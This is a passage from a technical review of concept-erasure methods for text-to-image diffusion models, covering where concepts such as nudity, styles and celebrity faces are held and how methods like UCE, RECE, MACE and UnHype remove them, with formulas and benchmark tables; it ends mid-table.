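*TEA* (Text Encoder Alignment; Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the text encoder to encode explicit prompts as if they were harmless, and leaves the denoiser unchanged. A language model wrote 50 explicit prompts and, for each, five harmless versions that keep the rest of the scene. A small network called a discriminator learns to classify each token's encoding as coming from an explicit or a harmless prompt. At the same time, the encoder learns to encode explicit prompts so that the discriminator classifies their tokens as harmless. Because the encoder could otherwise achieve this by scrambling every encoding, a second objective keeps the encodings of harmless prompts close to the original ones.

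The paper justifies this design with a bound. The chance that an explicit prompt produces nudity is at most the chance that a harmless prompt does, plus the largest gap any classifier can achieve between how often it labels explicit and harmless encodings as explicit. Suppose harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time, and the best possible classifier labels 60% of explicit encodings and 55% of harmless ones as explicit. The gap is five percentage points, so explicit prompts produce nudity at most 6% of the time. However, the bound applies only to prompts like those in the two sets, and someone trying to defeat the edit can look for others. The discriminator may also miss differences that a better classifier would find.

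Training takes about five seconds. Farashah and colleagues compared TEA with older methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using three sets of prompts that others had designed to get past safeguards.

| Method | Average share of attack prompts that produced nudity | FID on everyday captions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 92.58% | not given |
| ESD | 32.62% | 11.96 |
| SalUn | 4.03% | 36.44 |
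| AdvUnlearn | 1.38% | 14.37 |
| TEA | 1.14% | 13.96 |

TEA's lead over AdvUnlearn is small on both measures, so its main advantages are speed and compatibility with newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA cut the average from 42.79% to 7.49%, while two alternatives cut it only to about 25%. TEA also lowered the CLIP score from 32.25 to 31.13, a larger drop than either alternative caused. The edited encoders also reduced nudity in FLUX.1-dev, another transformer model, without further training.

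This portability is a drawback when the weights are public. The denoiser is unchanged, so the protection lasts only as long as people run it with the edited encoder.

### Limiting the damage at each training step

Flux, the family that includes FLUX.1-dev, has no separate cross-attention layers for ESD-x to train. It also relies on a text encoder called T5, which is built more for sentences than for single words. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the three words whose T5 encodings were closest to "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl". Methods that use these similarities to decide which concepts to protect would choose badly here, so *EraseAnything++* uses a language model to pick unrelated concepts instead.

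EraseAnything++ applies ESD's formula to the velocities that Flux predicts. It trains a small LoRA adapter and penalises attention from the image to the unwanted word. During training it shuffles the words in the prompt, so that the edit doesn't depend on where the word appears.

Its main addition is a limit on damage. Most methods add an erasure loss and a preservation loss together with fixed weights, and hope that the balance is right. EraseAnything++ instead treats erasure as the goal and preservation as a constraint. Each training step should reduce the erasure loss as much as possible without letting the preservation loss rise faster than a tolerance τ. Let g_e and g_p be the gradients of the two losses. If following g_e would respect the limit, the method uses it unchanged. Otherwise it uses

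d = g_e + λ · g_p, where λ = (−g_p · g_e − τ) / ‖g_p‖²

In a model with only two weights, where g_e = (3, −2), g_p = (0, 1) and τ = 0.5, the product g_p · g_e is −2. This is below the limit of −0.5, so λ = (2 − 0.5) / 1 = 1.5 and d = (3, −0.5). The step keeps all its movement in the first weight, which does no harm, and loses most of the harmful movement in the second. Computing both gradients at every step would double the computation, so in practice the program adjusts λ based on how the preservation loss changes from step to step.

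On Flux, EraseAnything++ reduced NudeNet's detections from 605 to 182, while ESD-u left 312. UCE, which calculates new weights directly, left 173 but raised FID from 21.32 to 30.71, whereas EraseAnything++ raised it only to 21.67. The constraint seems to have helped only modestly on still images, since the earlier version of the method, which lacked it, left 199 detections at an FID of 21.75. The constraint protects only what the preservation loss measures. Fan and colleagues write that their method had the lowest attack success rate on every benchmark, but their results show this for only one of four. They also made a version for video.

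### Training on the model's own outputs

Each step of generation starts from the result of the previous one. Concept Ablation trains on noisy versions of pictures from the original model. After the edit, the steps produce different results, and these half-finished pictures may look unlike anything in the training set. In *OPSD-Erase*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch is why many erasures remain incomplete.

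The method generates training examples with the current version of the edited model. Starting from noise, the model generates a picture from a prompt containing the erased concept, such as "cat", and the program saves every intermediate state. At each state, a frozen copy of the original model computes the step it would take if the prompt contained "dog" instead, and the edited model is trained to take that step for "cat". Other runs use unrelated prompts, for which the edited model is trained to match the original exactly. Each run has only ten steps to save time.

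To check the explanation, Zheng and colleagues measured how far each edited model's steps were from the safe ones along its own path. The error grew for Concept Ablation as the path moved away from the original model's. It was substantial throughout for UCE and a third method, and stayed low for OPSD-Erase. But a larger error did not always mean worse erasure. After the researchers erased cats from Stable Diffusion 1.4, reworded prompts produced cats in 1% of pictures for both Concept Ablation and OPSD-Erase.

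The measurements also did not include ESD, a 2023 method that trains on the edited model's own half-finished pictures. OPSD-Erase differs from ESD in other ways, such as moving the model towards a safe target and training explicitly on unrelated prompts, so any advantage over ESD could come from these differences.

That advantage is large in the paper's own tests. OPSD-Erase removed ten objects at once from Z-Image, a recent flow-matching model, and gave each a replacement, such as an apple for a banana. None of the ten appeared in any test picture afterwards, whereas after an ESD-style edit they still appeared in 3% to 50% of pictures, depending on the object. The ESD-style edit also lowered the model's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their prompts, from 61.21 to 15.24, while OPSD-Erase lowered it to 60.07. Erasing the ten objects one after another also worked, and later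 edits did not bring back the earlier objects.

The nudity results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are harder to interpret. OPSD-Erase reduced the share of unsafe images on I2P from 34.69% to 0.54%. The same comparison gives 31.15% for ESD, which would mean that ESD barely works, but Gandikota and colleagues had reported that it removed 83% of nudity. Some of the baseline figures follow an earlier paper's protocol, and a different variant or strength of ESD might explain the gap.

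Zheng and colleagues note that their method takes more resources to train than simpler ones and that a badly chosen replacement could teach the model something unnatural or biased. They tested only text prompts, not image inputs or editing tools, and they assumed that nobody would train the model again after its release.

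## Where inside a model are concepts held?

Anyone who fine-tunes a model to remove a concept has to choose which weights to train, and the methods above mostly select them by layer type. ESD-x trains cross-attention, ESD-u trains the other layers of the denoiser, and TEA trains the text encoder. If a concept depended on only a few layers, an edit could change those and leave the rest of the model alone. Researchers have looked for such layers since 2023 and often find some, but the layers differ between models, and a layer where a concept is easy to detect can be a bad place to remove it.

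### Causal tracing

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing, a technique from research on language models. It compares three runs of the model on one prompt. A normal run produces, for example, a house in the style of Van Gogh. In a corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Van Gogh", and the style disappears. A restored run uses the same corrupted prompt, but at every denoising step the program replaces one layer's output with its output from the normal run. If the style comes back, that layer can carry the style by itself. Repeating the restored run for every layer shows which layers can do this.

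The researchers used CLIP score to judge whether a concept had returned, and based the threshold on people's ratings of a small set of pictures. Their captions covered objects, styles, colours and actions.

Many of the 70 layers in Stable Diffusion's U-Net could restore a concept, and which ones did depended on the kind of concept. The first self-attention layer restored styles but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. The researchers were surprised that most of these layers were self-attention and convolutional layers, not the cross-attention layers where the prompt enters.

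In the text encoder, by contrast, only the first self-attention layer could restore a concept, at the last token of the words that name it. This was true for all four kinds of concept. Basu and colleagues then edited that layer with a method called Diff-QuickFix, which calculates new values for one matrix in under a second. The edit removed styles and objects, while the same edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers had little effect.

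In this case, the concept could be edited where tracing found it. But, as with TEA, the denoiser is unchanged and can still produce the style if something other than the usual words triggers it.

### Giving different layers different prompts

A year later, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that this result did not hold for every model. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also had a single decisive layer in its text encoder, but SDXL, a larger version with two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd, an image model that uses T5, did not. In the denoiser, only about 5% of SDXL's layers could restore a concept, and no layer in DeepFloyd did so strongly.

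LocoGen is a replacement for causal tracing that gives most cross-attention layers the original prompt and a few layers a different one. Most layers might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while two receive "a painting". If the style disappears, those two layers control it. LocoGen looks for the shortest run of adjacent layers that has this effect. Trying only adjacent layers keeps the search short. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are 54,740 ways to choose three of them but only 68 runs of three in a row.

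The table gives the layer where the controlling run starts in each model. "Facts" here means who holds an office, such as the US presidency.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt |

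The runs were two to five layers long. Five people compared pictures made with and without the replaced prompt, and confirmed the expected change in 92.58% of cases. OpenJourney has the same architecture as Stable Diffusion 1.5 but was trained further on pictures from Midjourney, another generator. The controlling layers were the same in both models, so fine-tuning may not move them much.

LocoGen and causal tracing test different things, though LocoGen seems to contradict causal tracing's finding that cross-attention is mostly unimportant. Causal tracing tests whether one layer is enough to bring a concept back, while LocoGen tests whether the concept disappears when a few layers no longer receive its name. LocoGen examines only cross-attention, so it could not have found a concept anywhere else. Neither method shows which weights store the look of a Van Gogh painting.

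### Diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended the search to three newer image models: PixArt-α, Flux and SANA. Instead of trying every run of layers, they calculated how much each block's attention adds to the picture on behalf of a given word. Attention layers work in several parallel units called heads. For one word and one region of the picture, the score is

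contribution = ‖ Σₕ aₕ · vₕ · Wₕ ‖

where aₕ is the share of attention that the region gives the word in head h, vₕ is the word's value, and Wₕ is the matrix that converts the head's result back into the region's representation. The score accounts for the size of what a word adds as well as the attention it gets. A word with half the attention but a converted value of length 0.2 contributes 0.1, while a word with a tenth of the attention and a converted value of length 3 contributes 0.3.

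The researchers averaged these scores over regions, prompts and random starts to rank the blocks. They then checked the ranking by giving the top blocks a neutral prompt, much as LocoGen does. Flux has no separate text input at each block, so they ran it once with the original prompt and once with the neutral one, and copied the neutral text representations into the chosen blocks.

SANA concentrated concepts in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely. Results also varied with the kind of concept. In Flux, the neutral prompt removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities more effectively than animals. Replacing the prompt in four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks removed about 80% of the artists' styles tested, but removing Picasso's style took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12. Simple, abstract styles seemed to need fewer blocks than detailed ones, although this pattern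 came from giving GPT-4o lists of artists and asking what they had in common.

The ranking finds good blocks quickly, but not always the best ones. The researchers also tried every run of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α, which took about 28 times as long. The best run reduced a measure of style similarity by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the six highest-scoring blocks.

### Details that the prompt leaves open

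All of these tests trace a word in the prompt, but a model also has to fill in details the prompt leaves out. "A photo of a person" doesn't specify a gender or an age, yet the picture will usually show both.

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where such details take shape. They generated pictures from vague prompts, recorded each layer's activations (the numbers it outputs) and labeled the pictures with an image classifier. For each layer and generation step, they then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, predictions were clearly more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. This makes sense, because cross-attention brings in information from the prompt, and the prompt doesn't specify gender. The researchers suggest that self-attention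 starts from chance differences in the noise and makes the picture's regions consistent with one another.

They tested this by trying to even out the mix of people the model generates. The measure below is the distance from the target mix, so lower is better. Steering here adds a fixed direction to the activations during generation.

| Change | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
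| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering worked much better after self-attention, but fine-tuning self-attention gave better results only for gender. Results were worse for age and race, and the age mix ended up slightly further from the target than with no fine-tuning at all. So a layer can be a good place to steer an image during generation without being the best one to fine-tune.

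Zaleska and colleagues did not test nudity, but nudity is often this kind of detail, which would help explain why ESD-u removed more of it than ESD-x.

### Splitting activations into features

A layer is a coarse unit, since every concept passes through it. Individual activations are not much better, because each number usually takes part in representing many things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It converts an activation vector h into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list:

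f = ReLU(W_enc · h + b),  ĥ = W_dec · f

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalises using many features at once. Ideally, each feature then represents one recognisable thing, such as a parachute, and removing the feature removes that thing from the output.

*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes two ways of using autoencoder features on image models. SAeUron switches off features from an autoencoder trained without a particular target concept, while SAEmnesia uses supervision to tie a concept to particular neurons. The number of features that represent nudity therefore depends partly on how the autoencoder was trained. If training rewards giving each concept its own neuron, the autoencoder will tend to produce one for nudity, even if the generator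 itself does not represent nudity so separately.

Xie and colleagues' own method, CLEAR, doesn't choose a fixed number of features. It gives each of its autoencoder's 131,072 features a weight between zero and one. A language model writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a stunt performer over a desert with and without a parachute. The weight is

1 − (the feature's activation without the concept ÷ the highest such activation of any feature)

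Suppose three features have activations of 0, 1 and 4 on the prompts without a parachute, and 4 is the highest. Their weights are 1, 0.75 and 0. If a new prompt activates them at 3, 2 and 5, CLEAR marks 3, 1.5 and 0 for removal. It then converts these amounts back into an activation vector, multiplies the vector by a strength, usually 10, and subtracts the result. At that strength, CLEAR pushes the activations well past the point where the parachute features would be gone.

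The weighting gives the full weight of 1 to any feature that was inactive on all the prompts without the concept, even one that has nothing to do with parachutes. This could be one reason the edited models follow their prompts less closely.

### How deep is nudity?

CLEAR also learns which depth to work at. During training, it spreads weight over all the candidate blocks, then gradually concentrates it on the one where features specific to the concept stand out most from shared ones. It selected block 2 for springer spaniels, block 6 for parachutes and block 18 for nudity.

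The numbers refer to the 24 blocks of the T5 text encoder, not to the transformer that generates the video, although Xie and colleagues present the result as a finding about text-to-video diffusion transformers. The result locates where the meaning of a prompt is easiest to edit, but not where the video model draws bodies. The method also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it counts as steering rather than erasure.

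On Wan 2.2, the share of frames with nudity fell from 67.3% to 11.1%. T2VUnlearning, which retrains the model, reduced it to 18.6%. For ten kinds of object, the average fell from 61.8% to 12.8%.

The evidence that objects are held in shallow blocks and nudity in deep ones is weak. CLEAR chose block 18 for cassette players and chainsaws too. For springer spaniels, CLEAR chose block 2, which left the dogs in 4.8% of frames, while a slower manual search found that block 12 removed them completely.

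Testing nudity removal at different depths is more informative. The table shows the results alongside the error rate of a linear classifier trained to tell explicit prompts from harmless ones at the same block.

| Block edited | Classifier error | Frames with nudity | Match to the prompt (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.3% | 0.231 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 6.2% | 0.081 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.102 |
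| 14 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.074 |
| 18 | 0.5% | 32.9% | 0.193 |
| 22 | 0.5% | 28.0% | 0.185 |

The classifier detected nudity with more than 95% accuracy at every depth of the encoder. Editing the earlier blocks removed nearly all the nudity but left the videos largely unrelated to their prompts. Editing block 18 did the least damage, although editing some other blocks removed more nudity.

The 32.9% for block 18 is also three times the 11.1% in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a weaker setting might account for it. At a strength of 8 instead of 10, CLEAR left nudity in 28.4% of frames, with a prompt match of 0.194. Editing the two highest-ranked blocks together was worse than editing the best one alone, and left nudity in 30.1% of frames.

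### From finding a concept to removing it

The case for editing only the parts of a model where a concept is found is strongest for artists' styles. Zarei and colleagues removed 30 styles from PixArt-α by fine-tuning either the whole model or only the five highest-scoring blocks, using the noise-based objective from Concept Ablation. Both methods removed the styles about equally well, but fine-tuning only the five blocks did less damage to other styles and to picture quality. It also ran 15% to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory. The researchers set up this test for styles and copyrighted characters, and did not try to remove celebrities or nudity.

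Editing the layers that control a concept doesn't always remove it. In DeepFloyd, LocoGen could find such layers for a given prompt, but the concept remained after Basu and colleagues edited the weights there. They attribute this to DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5. In CLIP, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so the last token of a name holds most of the name's meaning, and their edit changes how the model responds to that token. In T5, tokens draw on one another in both directions, so the meaning spreads to other tokens, which the edit doesn't touch.

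Even in Stable Diffusion, nudity is hard to remove cleanly by editing the first block of the text encoder, where causal tracing had located every kind of concept. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* tests two such edits. Diff-QuickFix left some nudity and made the pictures match ordinary captions less well. Training the first block to output random directions for explicit prompts removed almost all the nudity but ruined the model's other pictures. The paper's explanation is that early blocks hold fragments of meaning that many concepts share, and that complete meanings form only in the later blocks.

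HiRM, the paper's own method, therefore separates the place of the update from the place of the effect. It changes weights only in the first block but judges the result at the last one. For prompts that contain the concept, training shrinks

(1/T) · Σₜ ‖hₜ − c · rₜ‖²

where T is the number of tokens, hₜ is the last block's output for token t, rₜ is a random direction and c sets the strength. The blocks in between stay frozen. A second version replaces the random directions with the encoding of an anchor concept.

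| Edit to the text encoder | Nudity on 931 I2P prompts | CLIP score on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.81% | 0.310 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 7.09% | 0.273 |
| Update the first block, aim at the first block | 0.75% | 0.187 |
| Update the first block, aim at the last block (HiRM) | 2.47% | 0.301 |

HiRM achieved this without a preserve set. The last two rows change the same block, so knowing where to edit was not enough, and most of the difference between them came from what the edit was aimed at.

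Editing one part of a model can leave it able to produce the concept through other parts. Flux processes prompts with two text encoders, CLIP and T5, and HiRM changes only CLIP. On one set of attack prompts, HiRM cut the share of images with nudity from 88.42% to 37.89%. An adapted version of ESD, which changes the denoiser, cut it to 41.05%. Using both cut it to 12.63%, which suggests that neither CLIP nor the denoiser holds the whole concept.

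Research on memorised images also suggests that concepts are not stored in one place. A model sometimes reproduces a training picture almost exactly, and some methods try to prevent this by deleting the few weights that seem to store it. *Finding DoRI* (2025) found that these methods could not truly remove the pictures without lowering the quality of the model's other output. Inputs that triggered the same picture lay far apart in the space of prompt encodings and could produce quite different activations inside the model. Different deletion methods also chose different weights for the same picture. Fine-tuning the model not to reproduce the picture from such inputs worked better, and required no assumption about where the picture was stored. A single picture should be about the easiest thing to store in one place, so it seems unlikely that something as varied as nudity is stored that way.

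### Faces compared with nudity

Much less is known about where models hold a person's identity, and almost all the evidence is about famous people. LocoGen's experiments on "facts" come close to testing this. When two layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 received "Joe Biden" and the others received "President of the United States", the picture changed to Biden. This shows where the model links an office to a person, but not where it holds the person's face. In DeepFloyd, two such links were in different places, with the British monarch controlled from layer 6 and the US president from layer 12.

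Zaleska and colleagues came somewhat closer to locating faces. SDXL usually generates a picture of Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden when prompted with "a photo of the USA president". They chose the 20 self-attention layers, out of 70, whose activations best predicted whether the picture would show Obama, and steered 100 pictures towards him.

| Layers steered | Pictures classified as Obama | Similarity to the original picture |
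|---|---|---|
| 20 best predictors | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

The chosen layers clearly matter more than others, but random layers also had a high success rate. Some of those pictures may have shown Obama anyway. If that doesn't explain the high rate, the result suggests that many layers can influence whose face appears.

The text encoder also gives some control over whether a model reproduces famous faces. On the video model Wan 2.2, CLEAR reduced the average facial similarity to five public figures from 0.496 to 0.015. A score near zero means no resemblance. On CogVideoX, another video model, it only reduced the average from 0.464 to 0.180.

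The HiRM paper combined a U-Net from which another method, SPEED, had erased 50 celebrities with a text encoder from which HiRM had erased nudity. The celebrities stayed erased, with recognition at 3.64% compared with 3.46% before. But accuracy on the people the model was supposed to keep fell from 88.48% to 79.30%. The nudity edit was not meant to affect names, so names and nudity may share parts of the text encoder.

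None of this work covers private people, who usually have no name in the text encoder to locate.

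## How can weights be rewritten or switched off directly?

Fine-tuning finds new weights through many small steps, but in some layers the link between a word and its effect on the picture is simple enough that a program can solve for the new weights in one step. Other methods set a small share of the existing weights to zero, or leave the model alone and attach a small module that suppresses the concept. Several of these methods can remove dozens of concepts at once, which matters if the concepts are real people. Someone who has the weights can undo some of these methods much more easily than others.

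### Solving for new weights in one step

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, which changes only the key and value matrices in cross-attention. These matrices act only on the text vectors, so UCE can specify exactly what each matrix should output. The erased concept's vector should produce the output that the anchor's vector used to produce, while the vectors in the preserve set should produce the same outputs as before.

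Let W₀ be an old matrix and W its replacement. Let c stand for the vector of an erased concept, a for the vector of its anchor, and p for the vector of a preserved concept. UCE chooses the W that minimises

Σ ‖W c − W₀ a‖² + Σ ‖W p − W₀ p‖²

where the first sum runs over the erased concepts and the second over the preserved ones. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points. The total error has its minimum where its derivative is zero, which gives

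W (Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ) = Σ W₀ a cᵀ + Σ W₀ p pᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket on the left gives the new matrix:

W = (Σ W₀ a cᵀ + Σ W₀ p pᵀ) (Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

Researchers call this a closed-form edit because a formula gives the new weights directly. The edit changes the key and value matrices in every cross-attention layer. The anchor might be "art" for an artist's name, or the empty prompt for nudity.

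Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, timed UCE at 1.2 seconds on one graphics card, compared with about an hour for ESD. UCE changed 2.23% of the U-Net's weights. Its formula doesn't require the vectors to come from text, and *PIU* (2026) sets out the same calculation for models whose input represents a person's identity.

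### Why concepts that nobody listed also change

Suppose that text vectors have only two numbers and the old matrix is the identity, which returns every vector unchanged. The developer wants to send (1, 0) to zero and preserve (0.6, 0.8). The first bracket in the formula is the matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and the second has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives the new matrix, with rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1).

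This matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 0) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, as the developer asked. But it turns (0, 1), which is on neither list, into (0.75, 1).

This happens because the preserved vector is a mixture, 0.6 of (1, 0) plus 0.8 of (0, 1). Before the edit, the (1, 0) part produced the 0.6 in the vector's output. That part now produces nothing, so the (0, 1) part has to produce the 0.6 as well, and it does so wherever it occurs. As a result, the unlisted concept now produces some of what the erased concept used to produce.

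UCE reduces this effect. The inverse in the formula exists only if the listed vectors span every dimension of the text vectors (768 for CLIP). UCE therefore adds one extra preserved vector per dimension, which discourages changes in every direction. Adding these to the example with a weight of 0.1 gives a matrix with rows (0.13, 0.56) and (0, 1). The unlisted vector now moves only to (0.56, 1), but 13% of the erased concept's output remains and the preserved vector shifts slightly.

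Side effects in real models can be small when there are few edits. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, with no other objects on the preserve list. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures, compared with 12.6% after erasure with ESD-u. It recognised the other nine objects in 79.8% of their pictures, slightly more than the 78.2% for the original model.

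The damage grows with the number of edits. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest in the preserve set.

| Artists erased | CLIP score on everyday captions | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

The researchers suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. Part of the reason may be that a matrix acting on 768 numbers can satisfy at most 768 independent constraints exactly. The preserve set also matters a great deal. A later comparison also used UCE to erase 100 artists, but while preserving only 100 others, and measured an FID of 77.72.

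Upman, Jain and Gowda offer a more visual explanation of side effects in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026). The vector for a cartoon character also encodes things that all cartoons share, so removing the whole vector harms other characters. Their method, CARE, works during generation and removes a corrected direction instead:

d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

Here t is the target's value vector, the rows of B are the value vectors of M concepts to keep, and γ sets the balance. If t is (1, 1), the only concept to keep has the value vector (0, 2), and γ is 0.5, then d is (2, 0.22). The removal now acts almost entirely on the first number, which is zero for the concept to keep.

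When erasing Snoopy, CARE changed pictures of Mickey Mouse less than an older method that removes the whole vector (an FID of 4.43 compared with 5.72), and it erased Snoopy slightly better. But when erasing both characters together, CARE removed less of Mickey, lowering his CLIP score from 26.57 to 22.55, while the older method lowered it to 19.93. Protecting what concepts share can therefore make erasure less complete.

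### Repeating the edit

A UCE edit redirects the vector for "nudity", but another vector may produce nearly the same output from the new matrices. RECE, the method that Gong and colleagues introduced, calculates such a vector and erases it too. It looks for the c′ that makes the edited matrices produce what the original matrices produced for c:

c′ = (λI + Σ WᵀW)⁻¹ (Σ WᵀW₀) c

The sums run over all the edited key and value matrices. The λ term keeps c′ short, because erasing a short vector changes the matrices less. Without this term, the model became much worse at drawing unrelated things. RECE then puts c′ through the UCE formula, calculates a new c′ from the result, and repeats. For nudity, RECE ran three rounds in 3.4 seconds. After that, the vectors RECE found no longer produced nudity, and erasing them would only have damaged the model.

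The two-dimensional example shows how each round can damage unlisted concepts. The edited matrix can only produce multiples of (0.75, 1). The closest of these to the erased concept's old output is (0.36, 0.48), which comes from the input (0, 0.48). That input points in the same direction as the unlisted vector (0, 1), so erasing the input would also remove the unlisted concept. Real text vectors have far more dimensions, which makes such overlaps easier to avoid.

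On the I2P prompts, NudeNet made 646 detections with the original model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. RECE changed everyday pictures slightly more than UCE did. Prompts that an attacker prepares without access to the model produced nudity 13% of the time after RECE, compared with 33% after UCE. Attacks that use the model's weights still succeeded about 65% of the time after RECE, compared with about 80% after UCE.

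RECE removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. Detections of explicit female body parts fell from 204 to 8, while detections of explicit male body parts fell from 56 to 10. Gong and colleagues attribute this difference to the word they erased, "nudity". In 60 images the original model generated from that prompt, NudeNet found 89 explicit female body parts and one male. An edit based on a word removes what the model associates with that word, which may be narrower than what the developer intended.

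### Combining small adapters

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to remove many concepts at once and combines closed-form edits with LoRA adapters. It builds on the observation that information about a concept spreads to the vectors for the words around it. When the researchers replaced the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

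The method therefore has three stages:

1. A least-squares edit cleans the surrounding words. It makes "photo" in a prompt about the erased concept produce the same keys and values as "photo" in a prompt about an anchor.
2. For each concept, the program generates eight pictures and uses a segmentation model to mark where the concept appears. It then trains a small LoRA adapter for 50 steps to reduce the attention that those regions pay to the concept's name.
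3. Another least-squares edit merges the adapters into one set of matrices. For each erased concept, the merged matrices should produce what that concept's own adapter would produce. For everything on the preserve list, they should produce what the original model did.

The adapters train mostly on the later part of generation. Early on, a portrait of Bill Clinton is a vague face that could become anyone, so changing the model at that stage would also affect portraits of other people, such as Bill Murray.

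Lu and colleagues tested this on 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws very recognisably. They erased 100 from the model and kept the other 100, then ran a celebrity detector on the pictures it generated.

| Version | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| Cleaning the surrounding words only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
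| With adapters, averaged together | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| With adapters, merged by least squares | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| The same, trained mostly on later steps (MACE) | 4.31% | 84.56% |

Averaging the adapters erased nearly everyone, including most of the people the model was supposed to keep. MACE's precision comes mostly from the way it merges the adapters and from its focus on later steps. Performance still declined as the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues warn that this could be a problem for lists of thousands.

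MACE is also limited to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) considers it inapplicable to autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, but keeps UCE as a baseline for them.

### A new adapter for every prompt

A merged edit affects every prompt, including those unrelated to the erased people. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. It takes the CLIP encoding of each prompt and produces a LoRA adapter for that prompt alone. If the prompt names an erased celebrity, the adapter steers the image towards a substitute. Otherwise the adapter's weights are close to zero and the model behaves normally.

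Training such a network normally requires a finished adapter for every concept as an example to copy. UnHype instead gives the hypernetwork a step number as well as a concept. The network learns to change the adapter between consecutive steps just as one step of ordinary erasure training would. A single training run can then cover all 100 celebrities.

Wójcik and colleagues repeated the 100-celebrity test with several methods, including TRCE, from 2025.

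| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 20.41% | 33.28% |
| RECE | 23.98% | 37.85% |
| MACE | 3.52% | 81.81% |
| TRCE | 5.11% | 85.32% |
| UnHype | 0.46% | 86.35% |

UCE and RECE do badly here at both erasing and retaining people, so repeating a closed-form edit does not solve the problem of scale. UnHype erases people more completely than MACE or TRCE, but it beats TRCE at retaining people by only about one percentage point. These scores all come from a celebrity detector, so they don't measure whether a friend of the person would still see a resemblance.

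UnHype also reduced nudity, cutting NudeNet detections from 743 to 8 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 605 to 32 on Flux. Two kinds of prompt attack succeeded 0% and 1.05% of the time.

### Grouping related concepts

MACE trains a separate adapter for each concept it removes, so the amount of training grows with the number of concepts. Removing many concepts can also weaken the model's ability to generate whatever they have in common. For example, after the removal of 30 celebrities, a model may have trouble generating people at all.

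*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called SuPLoRA. A language model groups the concepts under broader ones, such as celebrities under "person", or macaws and bald eagles under "bird". The concepts in each group share one adapter.

SuPLoRA designs its adapters to protect the broader concept. A LoRA adapter adds A·B·h to a layer's output, where h is the input vector, B selects which parts of h the adapter uses, and A turns them into a change in the output. SuPLoRA fixes B in advance so that it responds only to directions at right angles to the vectors for "person", and trains only A. For any of those vectors, B·h is zero, so the adapter adds nothing, whatever the values in A. If "person" is (1, 0) and a celebrity is (0.8, 0.6), the adapter can use only the 0.6, which is the part that distinguishes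 the celebrity from people in general. SuPLoRA then merges the groups' adapters much as MACE does.

Tu and colleagues tested the method by erasing 30 celebrities, 30 kinds of object and four explicit terms from one model.

| Measure | UCE | MACE | SuPLoRA |
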